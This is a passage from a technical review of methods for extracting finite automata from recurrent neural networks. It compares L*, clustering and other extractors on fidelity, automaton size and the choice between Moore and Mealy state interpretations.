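| 5 | 25 | 30,111 | 39 | 124 |
| 6 | 46 | none found | 257 | 12 |
| 7 | | | 291 | 4 |
| 8 | | | 316 | 9 |
| 9 | | | 346 | 13 |
| 10 | | | 431 | |

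The five-state automaton agreed with the network on almost 34,000 random tests before one showed a difference. This suggests that they disagree on something like 1 random string in 34,000, although a single counterexample gives only a very rough estimate. At that rate, a test on 1,000 random strings would show perfect agreement 97% of the time. The 100% scores of the other two groups are therefore compatible with Muškardin's thousands of states. A network can agree with the textbook DFA on nearly every string anyone is likely to try, even if describing the network exactly takes a far larger automaton.

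The figures from Slimi and colleagues also show that a perfect score may not mean the automaton always agrees with the network. Their network for grammar 6 was 99.89% accurate on the target. If the three-state automaton they extracted is correct for that grammar, it must disagree with the network on the 0.11% of strings the network got wrong, so the reported 100% agreement must have been rounded or measured on other strings.

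### Finding mistakes in automata that passed

Muškardin also checked automata that one method had accepted with another method's tests, this time using networks trained on balanced parentheses. Weiss and colleagues' program accepted its hypothesis after finding the counterexamples `))` and `(())`. Tests built from that hypothesis found further counterexamples in less than five seconds each, and tests that favour transitions between different states took at most 0.03 seconds.

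Random sampling also stopped after two counterexamples. Muškardin had set the tolerated error to 0.001 and the tolerated risk to 0.01, so by the formula in the previous section the final hypothesis had passed 6,685 random tests. The random W-method then found each new counterexample in only 166 tests on average, and the transition-focused tests never needed more than 14. These counterexamples are consistent with the guarantee, which covers only strings drawn in the same way as the random tests.

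In Weiss and colleagues' own experiment, the same partition-based program reached nesting depth 8. It stopped much earlier on Muškardin's networks, so its success on one network is weak evidence of how it will do on another, even when both have learned the same task.

### Automata scored against the target language

The largest comparison of extraction methods seems to favour clustering hidden states over L*. In *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024) trained 3,600 networks according to the abstract, or 3,200 according to the methods section. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of second-order network on the Tomita grammars and four languages of balanced brackets, with ten random starting points for each combination. They extracted DFAs from each network with L* and by clustering, and scored them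 all on strings labelled according to the target language.

For networks fully trained on the Tomita grammars, clustering and L* extracted about equally accurate automata. Clustering usually produced fewer than ten states, while L* sometimes produced more than 200 for grammar 5, which needs four. The methods differed more when Dave and colleagues stopped training as soon as a network passed 85% accuracy, so that none got above 90%. L* then failed to extract a valid DFA from the LSTMs and GRUs for grammars 3 and 7, and its results for grammars 5 and 6 varied widely between starting points. Clustering produced automata that were more consistent and closer to the target.

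They conclude that clustering is the better method, especially for imperfect networks. Clustering is better for recovering the language because it smooths over the network's errors, but the resulting automaton reproduces the network less faithfully. If the network is 88% accurate on the test strings, an automaton that recovers the language perfectly disagrees with the network on 12% of them. Muškardin's results don't contradict these, because Muškardin was looking for the errors that clustering smooths over. Both studies found that L* produces many more states than the language needs, and they disagree only on whether that is a fault.

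The design also favours clustering. Dave and colleagues made five DFAs per network by clustering and kept the one that best matched the correct labels on a validation set, whereas L* had only the network's answers.

Their measure of stability, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten starting points, has a similar problem. For grammar 6, the networks' own accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16% for LSTMs and 24% for GRUs, so automata that describe them correctly have to vary just as much.

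Some of L*'s extractions fail by either standard, though. On the bracket languages, several of its DFAs from LSTMs and GRUs were less than 50% accurate, although these networks easily reached accuracies near 100%. If a network is wrong about at most 5% of strings and the automaton about more than half, they must disagree on at least 45%. Dave and colleagues noticed that the result depended heavily on the first few counterexamples. Their teacher followed Weiss and colleagues' approach, so these extractions may have failed because it accepted hypotheses too early, as in the runs without precautions.

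### A competition scored against the networks

The 2023 TAYSIR competition gives better evidence about fidelity, because its organisers compared each submission with the network's own outputs even where they knew the correct labels. They trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 11 for the classification track (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023, *TAYSIR Competition*). They left out networks that a simple clustering program could match, so the selection leans towards harder cases. Tasks 1 to 7 came from artificial regular languages, and tasks 9 and 10 came from context-free grammars. In tasks 8 and 11, the network had to tell enzymes from other proteins.

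Muškardin and colleagues won the competition with L* and the Kearns-Vazirani algorithm, using tests built from the hypothesis automaton. In *Results of Neural-Checker Toolbox in Taysir 2023 Competition*, Mayr, Yovine and colleagues (2023) used L* with random sampling. Each error in the table is the share of test strings on which the automaton and the network disagreed.

| Task | Network's accuracy on its own task | Muškardin and colleagues: error | States | Mayr and colleagues: error | States |
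|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 7.5% | 7,708 | 8.4% | 38,400 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| 6 | 99.7% | 0.002% | 18 | 0.001% | 2 |
| 7 | 100% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 73.0% | 32.68% | not given | 32.70% | 1 |
| 9 | 63.9% | 0.7% | about 200 | 3.1% | 33,700 |
| 10 | 64.7% | 1.5% | about 1,500 | 5.2% | 18,300 |
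| 11 | 59.8% | 0.8% | about 500 | 2.2% | 16,000 |

(Muškardin and colleagues' own report gives error percentages 100 times smaller than these for tasks 1, 9 and 11, apparently because it prints fractions with a percent sign.)

Task 11 shows most clearly that an automaton can match the network closely and still be inaccurate on the task. The network classified only 59.8% of proteins correctly, yet an automaton with about 500 states reproduced 99.2% of the network's answers. If both figures refer to the same strings, the automaton was wrong about 39% to 41% of proteins, which makes it almost useless for recognising enzymes.

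Something similar happened on a smaller scale in task 6, where the network was wrong about 0.3% of strings and Mayr and colleagues' two-state automaton differed from the network on only 0.001%. Assuming again that both figures come from the same strings, the automaton reproduced nearly all of the network's errors, so the network had apparently learned a simpler rule than the one behind its training data.

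Low errors here also need to be compared with the error of an automaton that always gives the same answer. On task 9, the organisers' clustering program had an error of 92.74% and another team's entry had 7.26%. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one always accepted and the other always rejected. A constant answer therefore seems to have matched this network about 93% of the time. On task 8, Mayr and colleagues tried several methods, and their best result was an automaton that rejects everything. The winners improved on it by only 0.02 percentage points, so nobody extracted a useful automaton from that network.

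An automaton with zero test error can still be wrong about strings that weren't tested. On tasks 2, 3 and 5, the two teams' automata differ in size by one state. Minimal automata of different sizes accept different languages, so unless the teams coded the input symbols differently, at least one automaton in each pair is wrong about some untested strings.

### Is a larger automaton a more faithful one?

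Muškardin argues that a larger extracted automaton is more faithful to the network, because every counterexample the teacher finds makes the hypothesis larger. This is partly right, since L* never produces more states than the network requires. Every automaton for the grammar 3 network with fewer than 3,945 states, including the five-state one, must therefore be wrong about some string. But this doesn't show how many strings the smaller automaton gets wrong, or whether the larger one gets fewer wrong. Muškardin concedes that size alone is "not an ideal measure" and partly for that reason ran the tests on balanced parentheses.

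A small example shows how a hypothesis can grow and get much worse. Suppose a network accepts every string over {0, 1} except 11. The first hypothesis of L* has one state and accepts everything, so it is wrong about a single string. The counterexample 11 then leads to the suffix 1 and to a hypothesis with three states:

| State | Output | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | accept | A | B |
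| B | accept | A | C |
| C | reject | A | A |

The hypothesis is right to give $\varepsilon$, 1 and 11 separate states, because the network treats them differently. But it also returns to the start state after reading 0, so it rejects 011, which the network accepts. On long random strings, this automaton spends one step in seven in state C, so it wrongly rejects about 14% of them. The next counterexample, such as 011, adds a fourth state and makes the automaton correct. If L* finishes, its automaton is faithful, but a time limit can stop it at a hypothesis far worse than an earlier, smaller one.

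This may be what happened with the email network, where L* had reached 134 states when its answers on the training strings were still close to random. It may also explain a pattern in Muškardin's second experiment on grammar 3. Tests built from the hypothesis needed 1,428 attempts to find a mistake in the five-state automaton but only 11 for the next one, which had 26 states. Muškardin attributes this to the larger hypothesis containing more information about the network, which leads to better tests. But the larger hypothesis may also have been wrong more often. The random tests, which didn't depend on the hypothesis, are easier to compare. They needed 33,929 attempts for the automaton with five states, 20,143 for the one with 21 and 30,111 for the one with 25. These counts vary a lot by chance, but they don't suggest that the extra states improved agreement.

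Weiss and colleagues measured the effect of automaton size on 40 poorly trained networks whose target DFAs had ten states and ten symbols. They extracted an automaton from each network several times, with time limits from 50 to 1,000 seconds. As the limit increased, the automata grew five- to sevenfold, from averages of 113–141 states to averages of 728–830. Agreement on the training strings rose by only four to six percentage points, to between 82% and 90%, so each extra point took more than a hundred states. The final automata still described the networks better than the target DFAs would have, since the networks were only 74% to 79% accurate on test strings.

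In the competition, larger automata were often less accurate. On tasks 1, 9, 10 and 11, Mayr and colleagues submitted automata with five to about 170 times as many states as the winners', and all four had higher errors. For task 11, L* ran for 21 hours without reaching its first equivalence query, so it built all 16,000 states by filling its observation table, without any counterexamples.

Task 1 is the clearest case against using size as a measure of faithfulness. The winning automaton, with 7,708 states, agreed with the network on all 10,000 validation strings, which the winners had also used to look for counterexamples, but it disagreed with the network on 7.5% of the organisers' test strings. Increasing the number of states from 200 to 7,708 had only reduced the error from about 12% to 7.5%. The network was 99.8% accurate on a regular language, so if the organisers used the same strings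 for both measurements, the DFA for that language would have disagreed with the network on only 0.2% of them. That DFA would have been more faithful than the winning automaton even though it ignores the network's errors, because L* learned individual errors and generalised them wrongly.

Rare errors can also account for most of an automaton's states. In the example above, rejecting the string 11 adds three states to an automaton that otherwise needs one, because it has to recognise each prefix of 11. In the same way, an isolated error on a string of $m$ symbols can add $m + 1$ states, or 51 for a string of 50 symbols. Muškardin's automaton for grammar 3 gained its 3,945 states from 85 counterexamples, about 46 for each. The networks' errors may be more systematic than this, but we can't tell from the number of states whether they affect one string in ten or one in a billion.

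People also can't read an automaton with thousands of states, and readability was one of the reasons for extracting it. Software can still search it for violations of a stated property, but the search is useful only if the automaton's transitions are right. For the grammar 3 network, a reader would probably learn more from the five-state DFA and a list of the strings it is known to get wrong.

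## Is a network's hidden state a Moore state or a Mealy state?

Output fidelity doesn't show how an automaton's states relate to a network's hidden states. Explaining the hidden states with the automaton requires deciding which vector goes with which automaton state, which differs between Moore and Mealy machines. Most networks allow both interpretations. For the output that comes with a given symbol, the hidden state just after the network reads the symbol is a Moore state, and the hidden state just before is a Mealy state.

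### Two readings of the same network

The networks in the earlier sections update their hidden state by $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and then output $y_t = f(h_t)$, which gives them the form of a Moore machine in the updated vector $h_t$. Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, draw the same parallel. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

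$$y_t = f(g(h_{t-1}, x_t)).$$

The output now depends on the previous vector and the current symbol, so the network has the form of a Mealy machine with the output function $\lambda(h, x) = f(g(h, x))$. This is the usual conversion from Moore to Mealy machines, applied to a machine whose states are vectors. It changes which vector we call the state, but not what the network computes.

Some networks allow only the Mealy reading, because their output layer also receives the current input. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a network whose recurrent layer keeps only the information that must last over time, and whose feedforward layer combines this memory with the input to produce the output. Two different symbols can then lead to the same hidden state but different outputs, so in general $y_t$ is not a function of $h_t$ alone. In the extreme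 case, a network that repeats its input can keep the same hidden state forever while the output layer copies each symbol. To turn such a network into a Moore machine, we have to enlarge its state, for example to the pair $(h_t, y_t)$.

A similar problem arises with an LSTM if we take only its memory vector as the state. The output layer usually reads the hidden vector, which the network computes from the new memory vector and a gate that depends on the current input. The memory vector alone therefore doesn't determine the output, but the memory and hidden vectors together do.

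### The coffee machine as a network

A network with two units can reproduce the coffee machine from the earlier sections. Let $x_t$ be 1 for a coin and 0 for the button, start both units at 0, and let

$$p_t = x_t, \qquad k_t = \max(0,\; p_{t-1} - x_t).$$

The network outputs "coffee" if $k_t = 1$, "beep" if $p_t = 1$ and "init" otherwise. Here it is on the input button, coin, coin, button, button:

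| Symbol read | none yet | button | coin | coin | button | button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state $(p, k)$ | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Output | init | init | beep | beep | coffee | init |
| Moore state | $q_0$ | $q_0$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_0$ |
| Mealy state | unpaid | unpaid | paid | paid | unpaid | unpaid |

The network reaches only these three vectors, one for each Moore state. The Mealy state "unpaid" covers two of them, (0, 0) and (0, 1), although their outputs differ, so labelling each hidden state with a Mealy state loses information. If coins and button presses are equally likely, the machine is in "paid" half the time, and the other half is split evenly between "init" and "coffee". Someone who knows only the Mealy label can then guess the current output correctly at most 75% of the time, while the Moore label determines it.

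The lost information concerns only the present output. The update does not depend on $k$, so this unit signals the coffee but has no effect on any later hidden state. A researcher with only the labels "paid" and "unpaid" would see $k$ vary within "unpaid" and might take it for noise, or for a sign that the automaton is missing a state. The Mealy machine accounts for $k$ on a transition, where pressing the button in "paid" produces coffee. To use a Mealy machine correctly, we have to label the previous vector $h_{t-1}$ and predict the output $f(h_t)$ from that label and the symbol $x_t$.

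The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a network has a single memory unit, $m_t = x_t$ with $m_0 = 0$, and its output layer takes $m_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ as input. It outputs "beep" for a coin, "coffee" for the button if $m_{t-1} = 1$, and "init" otherwise. It gives the same outputs as the two-unit network on every nonempty string, but it has only two hidden states, 0 and 1. The Moore states $q_0$ and $q_2$ both correspond to 0, so this network's hidden state doesn't show whether it has just served a coffee. Mealy labels fit the network exactly, whereas Moore labels add a distinction that is absent from its hidden state.

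A query learner can't distinguish these two networks. If both are assigned the same output for the empty string, L* learns the same three-state Moore machine from each. If neither is assigned one, it learns the same two-state Mealy machine from each. Both automata have perfect output fidelity for both networks. To choose the right labels, one has to look inside the network and check first whether the output layer receives the input directly.

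### Where the timing can go wrong

Both readings assume that the network produces one meaningful output per symbol and that each output goes with the right symbol. Several common set-ups break these assumptions.

The empty string is the simplest case. A Moore machine or DFA needs an output for it, and the network's output is $f(h_0)$. If all the training strings are nonempty, training never corrects this output directly. When $h_0$ is the zero vector and the output layer is linear, the output depends only on that layer's biases, which training has fitted to other strings. Yet when L* learns a DFA, its first membership query is the empty string, and it treats the result as part of the language. A wrong result adds at most one state to the minimal DFA, but it can also mislead the teacher. This may be what happened with the two-state automaton for Tomita grammar 7 in the previous section.

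A Mealy learner avoids the problem because it never queries the empty string. Some interfaces return no output for that string. In Muškardin's outline of an interface to a network, one method resets the hidden state and another encodes a symbol, feeds it to the network and returns the output. Nothing is returned before the first symbol, so a programmer who needs an output for the empty string has to add one. Computing it as $f(h_0)$ keeps the automaton faithful to the network, whereas copying it from the target language makes the automaton describe the target on that string. If $f(h_0)$ was never used in training, it makes more sense to leave the empty string out of the comparison.

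An off-by-one indexing error is more serious. A stepwise interface should return $f(h_t)$ after reading $x_t$, but a programmer might compute the output before the update and return $f(h_{t-1})$. The coffee machine's first output is then "init" whether the first symbol is a coin or the button. As a result, a Mealy learner finds the three-state machine with delayed outputs described earlier instead of the two-state one.

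Testing won't reveal this mistake if the equivalence queries use the same interface. The automaton agrees with the shifted outputs on every string, so its measured fidelity is 100%. Two warning signs are that all single-symbol queries get the same answer and that no state's output depends on the input. A network could show both signs without the mistake, so the surest check is to compute $f(h_1)$ directly for each symbol and compare it with what the interface returns.

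Many networks are trained only on their output at the end of a string. This causes no trouble if the training strings have many different lengths, because any step could be the last. But if every string has length 20, training never corrects the outputs at lengths 1 to 19. L* starts with the shortest strings, so it would build its automaton from these untrained outputs, and the automaton could match the network exactly without describing the task.

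Other networks accept or reject a string only after reading an end marker, written \$. To find out whether such a network accepts $w$, the learner should query $w\$$. The decision is then an output on a transition, and the hidden state before the marker is a Mealy state for that output. Applying $f$ to that hidden state need not give the network's decision on $w$. For example, a network that checks whether the number of 1s is even could keep the parity in a unit that does not affect $f$ and, only when the marker arrives, copy it into one that does. We should therefore compare the automaton's states with the hidden states from before the marker.

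A network may also be designed to give its outputs late. If it has to repeat the symbol it read $d$ steps earlier, over an alphabet of $k$ letters, a Mealy machine needs $k^d$ states to store the last $d$ symbols. A Moore machine needs $k^{d+1}$, because its state must also determine the current output. (These counts ignore the first $d$ steps, when there is nothing to repeat.) With two letters and a delay of five steps, the Mealy machine grows from one state to 32 and the Moore machine from two to 64, so the delay affects the size far more than the choice of machine does. If the length of the delay is known, the learner can remove it by adding $d$ filler symbols to every query and using only the last output.

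The mismatch is harder to repair when the output has a different length from the input, as in translation. Neco and Forcada (1997), in *Asynchronous translations with recurrent neural nets*, deal with tasks in which input and output advance at different rates. An extended Mealy machine, in which some transitions read or write no symbol, can describe such tasks. Alternatively, adding a blank symbol to both alphabets lets an ordinary Mealy machine read a blank while it finishes its output, or write one while it waits for more input. The position of the blanks then counts as part of the behaviour, so two networks that produce the same translation but pause at different points get different automata.

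### An extractor rebuilt for Moore machines

Researchers were extracting Mealy machines from networks long before query learning became popular. Tiño and Sajda, for example, did so in 1995 in *Learning and Extracting Initial Mealy Automata with a Modular Neural Network Model*. Jacobsson's extractor CrySSMEx also produced Mealy machines originally. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici rebuilt it for Moore machines in *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*.

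CrySSMEx works from recorded runs of a network instead of queries. It starts with all hidden states in one cell, so its first machine has a single state. In each round it splits cells whose vectors have different outputs, or whose vectors move to different cells on the same symbol. It then merges cells unless the recordings show that their future outputs could differ. While some cells are still ambiguous, the machine's outputs and transitions are probabilistic. CrySSMEx stops once the machine is deterministic.

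Jacobsson and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. They argued that a Moore machine is conceptually closer to the network if each hidden state has a unique output. They also expected Moore machines to be more readable and compact, and to suit new applications such as models of how a robot's senses and movements interact. The first reason fits networks with $y_t = f(h_t)$. Moore machines can't be more compact in their number of states, because a minimal Moore machine never has fewer states than the minimal Mealy machine for the same behaviour. Their diagrams may be more compact, however. With 30 input words and seven states, a Moore machine needs seven output labels, while a Mealy machine needs up to 210.

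Jacobsson and colleagues tested the new version on a network that predicts the next word in simple English sentences such as "boys that see girl like woman". The vocabulary had 30 words, including the end-of-sentence marker. The recurrent layer had 1,000 linear units with fixed random weights, and training adjusted only the layers that turned its state into a prediction. During training, female nouns appeared only as subjects and male nouns only as objects. The 200 recorded sentences reversed these roles, and the network still predicted a grammatical continuation at every point. For the automaton's outputs, they reduced each prediction to one of five classes: noun, singular verb, plural verb, "that" or end of sentence.

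After the first round, the machine had five states, one for each output, since a Moore state can't have two outputs. The second machine had seven states. Two of them predicted "that", and they differed in whether the male noun at the start of the sentence was singular or plural, which determines the form of the next verb. These small machines were easy to read. They showed, for example, that the network handled nouns in unfamiliar roles by almost always predicting "that" after a noun.

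The machines then kept growing until CrySSMEx stopped after 38 rounds. Jacobsson and colleagues call the results "very large (but correct)" and very difficult to read, although the plotted sizes stay within 50 states. They attribute the growth to the many points where several continuations are grammatical, because describing exactly how the network selects one takes many states. They suggest stopping at an earlier round for a readable machine and at a later round for an accurate one.

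"Correct" here means correct on the recordings. The 200 sentences of seven words contain 1,400 steps, while a machine with 50 states and 30 words has 1,500 possible transitions. Some of these transitions must be missing from the recordings, and probably most are, because the sentences all follow one pattern. Jacobsson and colleagues didn't run the Mealy version on the same network, so their experiment shows that the Moore version works but not that it works better.

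The published pseudocode for CrySSMEx seems to contain an index error of the kind described above. When a cell's output is ambiguous, CrySSMEx should separate the vectors in that cell by their own outputs, but the printed version pairs the hidden state at time $t$ with the output at time $t+1$. That would make sense in the Mealy version, where this output belongs to the transition that leaves the earlier state. The error may be only in the printed pseudocode, because the first machine's states do match their own outputs.

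A network can have the form of a Moore machine and still be unable to imitate some Moore machines. Paaßen and colleagues prove this for contractive echo state networks. Echo state networks have fixed recurrent weights, like the network above, and in a contractive one, reading the same symbol always brings two hidden states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Such a network can't reproduce the Moore machine for $ab^*$, the language of strings with one $a$ followed by any number of $b$s. After enough $b$s, the hidden states for $abbb\dots b$ and $bbbb\dots b$ are almost equal, so a continuous output function can't return 1 for the first and 0 for the second. The proof doesn't cover a network that chooses its most active output unit, because that choice isn't continuous. An arbitrarily small difference could then still change the answer in exact arithmetic, though hardly in practice.

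### Moore machines from game-playing networks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted Moore machines from networks that choose actions in games. At each step, the network receives an observation, such as a video frame, and outputs an action. The main tool is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The units in this layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, so the layer turns a continuous vector into a discrete code.

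They trained one autoencoder on the network's hidden states and another on its processed observations, and inserted both into the network. If this changed the network's behaviour too much, they trained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. They then ran it, recorded the transitions between the autoencoders' codes, built a Moore machine from these transitions and minimised it.

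The original networks for the Tomita grammars had ten hidden units. With 16 code units, the extracted machines had between 14 and 518 states before minimisation. After minimisation, they matched the textbook DFAs for every grammar except grammar 6, where 11 states remained instead of three. With eight code units, the machine for grammar 5 was also wrong. The original network classified all 100 test strings correctly, but the extracted machine, which had 115 states, misclassified 4% of them.

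For the Atari game Pong, machines with about 380 states shrank to three or four and kept the original network's perfect score of 21. For Breakout, the score fell from 773 to between 377 and 423, partly because the extracted machine didn't press the fire button after clearing the first board, a situation that was rare in the recordings. Scores measure fidelity only indirectly, because two players can reach the same score with different actions.

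Koul and colleagues used the minimal machines to find out how the networks use memory. They checked this on artificial tasks in which they knew the answer. In one, called Amnesia, the current observation is enough to choose the right action. In another, called Blind, the observations carry no information and the network has to count steps. The number of Moore states reflects the actions as well as the memory, and converting the machines to Mealy form separates the two:

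| Task | Moore states | Observation symbols | Mealy states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Blind | 10 | 1 | 9 or 10 |
| Pong (smallest machine) | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Freeway | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Mealy column follows from the transitions that Koul and colleagues report. In Amnesia and Pong, each observation leads to the same next state from every state, so all the Moore states merge into one. Blind has only one observation symbol, so each of its ten states has one transition. Together, these transitions must reach at least the nine states other than the start, so at most one pair of states can share a next state and merge.

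The result for Pong depends on whether the network chooses its action before or after the state transition, and Koul and colleagues describe both orders. When they explain how a network plays, it chooses action $a_t = \pi(h_t)$ and then uses the current observation to compute $h_{t+1}$. When they explain extraction, they record the action chosen after the transition. If the action comes after the transition, the Pong machine reacts to the current frame and needs no memory. If it comes before, the machine reacts to the previous observation and needs three Mealy states to store what kind it was. The action probably comes after, since the observation passes through the GRU before it reaches the action layer.

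### What minimisation can hide

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) later argued, in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that minimal machines are a poor starting point for understanding such networks. They found that one state of the minimal machine often covered frames that look completely different to a person and come from different situations in the game. They write that minimisation preserves the machine's logic without regard to what its states mean.

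They therefore kept the large machine and simplified only its diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without branches as one arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states in which the next state depends on the observation. They then removed all but one branch at each decision point where this didn't hurt the score. The table shows one machine per game, along with Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task:

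| Task | States before minimisation | Decision points | Decision points after removing branches | States after minimisation | Decision points after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 383 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 2,479 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 41 | 41 |

In all seven Atari games they studied, Danesh and colleagues could remove every decision point without lowering the score, which left a fixed sequence of actions that did not depend on the screen. The earlier conclusion about Pong, that the network reacts to each frame and uses no memory, is nearly the opposite. Both descriptions fit the recordings because the games were deterministic. The same actions always produce the same frames, so one can predict each action either from the frame or from the time since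 the start.

The last column of the table shows that minimisation created new decision points. The Pong machine with 383 states had none, but all three states of its minimal version are decision points. Merging only equivalent states can't do this, because if two equivalent states ignore the observation, the state that replaces them ignores it too.

The likely reason is missing data. The Pong machine has 383 states and 369 observation symbols, which makes 141,327 combinations, and the recordings probably cover only a few hundred. The minimisation method that Koul and colleagues cite was designed for machines with such gaps, and it can merge two states if no recorded transition distinguishes them. Suppose state A moves to "left" after frame 1, state B moves to "right" after frame 2, and the recordings don't include A after frame 2 or B after frame 1. If A and B have the same action, the method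 can merge them. The merged state moves to "left" after frame 1 and "right" after frame 2, so it appears to react to the frame, although A and B were each recorded with only one of the two frames.

The Lunar Lander scores also suggest that minimisation can change a machine's behaviour. One machine scored 204.9 before minimisation and 147 after. Some of this difference may be due to chance, but a minimal machine equivalent in every situation should score about the same. CrySSMEx has a similar weakness, because it merges cells when the recordings contain no evidence against it. Jacobsson and colleagues note that cell A may be compatible with B, and B with C, while A and C are clearly different. In their experiment, they merged all three anyway.

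L* doesn't have these gaps, because it would query the network to find out what happens in state A after frame 2. The answer might be of little use for understanding the game, though, because the game may never show frame 2 at that point. The automaton would then also describe how the network reacts to impossible sequences of frames, and it could need many more states to do so.

### How much the wrong choice costs a learner

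The choice between Moore and Mealy machines also affects how many queries a learner needs. Muškardin gives the most detailed figures, comparing two versions of an L*-style algorithm for partly random systems. One learns Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have random transitions and, like Moore machines, one output per state. The other learns stochastic Mealy machines, whose outputs are on the transitions.

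Muškardin generated random systems of both kinds with 5 to 50 states, and ran both learners on each:

| System | Stochastic Mealy learner compared with the MDP learner |
|---|---|
| 18 random stochastic Mealy machines | 53% to 96% fewer queries |
| 18 random MDPs | from 38% fewer to 73% more queries |

For one stochastic Mealy machine with 10 states and 15 outputs, the Mealy learner needed 19,000 runs of the system and the MDP learner needed 398,000. The difference is large because the equivalent MDP may have up to 150 states.

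Using an MDP learner on a Mealy-like system multiplied the number of queries by up to 26, while using a Mealy learner on an MDP multiplied it by at most 1.7. For three of the 18 random MDPs, the Mealy learner needed fewer queries than the MDP learner. However, each combination of settings had only one random system of each kind, so individual results may be due to chance.

A Mealy learner can be slower even though its final model is never larger, because it can't use the outputs to recognise states directly. If two states of an MDP have different outputs, an MDP learner can distinguish them immediately, whereas a Mealy learner has to compare what happens next. Muškardin gives this explanation for a simulated slot machine, where the Mealy learner needed 36% more runs. It needed fewer runs for the other five simulated systems, including 62% fewer for a model of a Bluetooth device. The Mealy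 learner's advantage disappeared when Muškardin used an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of recordings. The Mealy version was then more accurate for one of the six systems, the MDP version was more accurate for two, and there was little difference for the other three.

None of these systems was a neural network, and their query counts probably don't carry over directly to networks. Learning a random system requires repeating each query many times to estimate probabilities, so every extra state adds many queries. The deterministic networks considered so far need each query only once. The difference between Moore and Mealy learners can then be small or even reversed, as it was for the deterministic coffee machine, where the Moore learner needed fewer output queries.

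## Do the automaton's states correspond to regions of the hidden state?

An automaton can explain how a network works inside only if each of its states stands for some set of hidden vectors. A state correspondence makes this precise. It is a map $\mu$ from hidden vectors to automaton states such that

$$\mu(h_0) = q_0, \qquad \mu(g(h, x)) = \delta(\mu(h), x), \qquad f(h) = \lambda(\mu(h))$$

for every symbol $x$ and every hidden vector $h$ that the network can reach. The start vector maps to the start state. Reading a symbol and then applying the map gives the same state as applying the map and then following the automaton's transition. And every vector has the same output as its state. (For a Mealy machine the last equation becomes $f(g(h, x)) = \lambda(\mu(h), x)$, so vectors with different outputs can share a state.) Weiss and colleagues use these three conditions to compare two finite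 automata, but nothing in them requires the first machine to be finite.

### Exact agreement already gives a map

If a state correspondence exists, the automaton and the network agree on every string. The first two equations imply that the network's vector after any string maps to the automaton's state after that string, and the third implies that the two outputs are equal.

The converse holds for minimal automata. Suppose a minimal automaton agrees with the network on every string. Write $h(w)$ for the network's vector after the string $w$ and $q(w)$ for the automaton's state. We can try to define $\mu$ by $\mu(h(w)) = q(w)$. This fails only if two strings $u$ and $v$ lead to the same vector but different states.

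Suppose $h(u) = h(v)$. Then $h(uz) = h(vz)$ for every $z$, so the network gives the same output on $uz$ as on $vz$. The automaton agrees with the network, so it does too. The states $q(u)$ and $q(v)$ are therefore equivalent, and since a minimal automaton has no two equivalent states, they are equal. The map is therefore well defined, and the three equations follow by applying the definition to $\varepsilon$, $wx$ and $w$.

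The proof requires the automaton to be minimal. A four-state automaton that counts 1s modulo 4 can also compute parity, but it reaches different states after 1 and after 111. Since the parity network from the first section reaches the same vector after both strings, no function can map that vector to both states.

For a minimal automaton, then, an exact map from reachable hidden vectors to states exists if and only if the automaton's output matches the network's on every string. Showing that this map exists therefore reveals nothing about the inside of the network that its outputs couldn't. If the automaton is wrong about even one string, no exact map exists, so experiments on imperfect networks can only measure how close they come to one.

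### What the map leaves open

The proof does not use the positions of the vectors, so the sets that $\mu$ defines can have any shape. For example, a network with one hidden unit can count 1s, $h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t$, and have an output function that returns 1 if the count is odd. The map to the two-state parity automaton sends 0, 2, 4 and so on to "even" and the numbers in between to "odd". No single threshold separates the two sets, and the average of the "even" vectors 0 and 2 is the "odd" vector 1.

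A network may also distinguish hidden vectors that the minimal automaton merges into one state. The parity network, for example, has two vectors for "odd", (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the map sends both to the same state.

Finally, the map covers only vectors that some string reaches. If we change the hidden vector to one that no string reaches, we can still label it by the region it falls in, but the network may not behave as the label predicts. In the parity network, the next vector depends only on the sum of the two units, $s = a + b$. Reading a 0 leaves the sum unchanged, and reading a 1 turns it into $|s - 1|$. The line $a + b = 1/2$ separates "even" from "odd". Suppose we add 1 to unit $a$ while the network is at (1, 0). The new vector, (2, 0), is also on the "odd" side, farther from the line. But when the network then reads a 1, the sum becomes 1, which is still "odd", while the automaton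 moves to "even". The two disagree after every later string that contains a 1.

Here, a push that changes the sum by less than 1/2 leaves all later outputs on the correct side of 1/2. Casey's 1996 theorem concerns networks that tolerate such changes, which is a stronger property than giving the right outputs.

### Building an automaton from groups of vectors

The oldest extraction methods start from the regions. Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals, so a network with $d$ units has $q^d$ cells. They then built an automaton from the cells, using one vector from each cell to determine its output and transitions, as the teacher of Weiss and colleagues does. With two intervals per unit, eight units give 256 cells and 50 units give about $10^{15}$.

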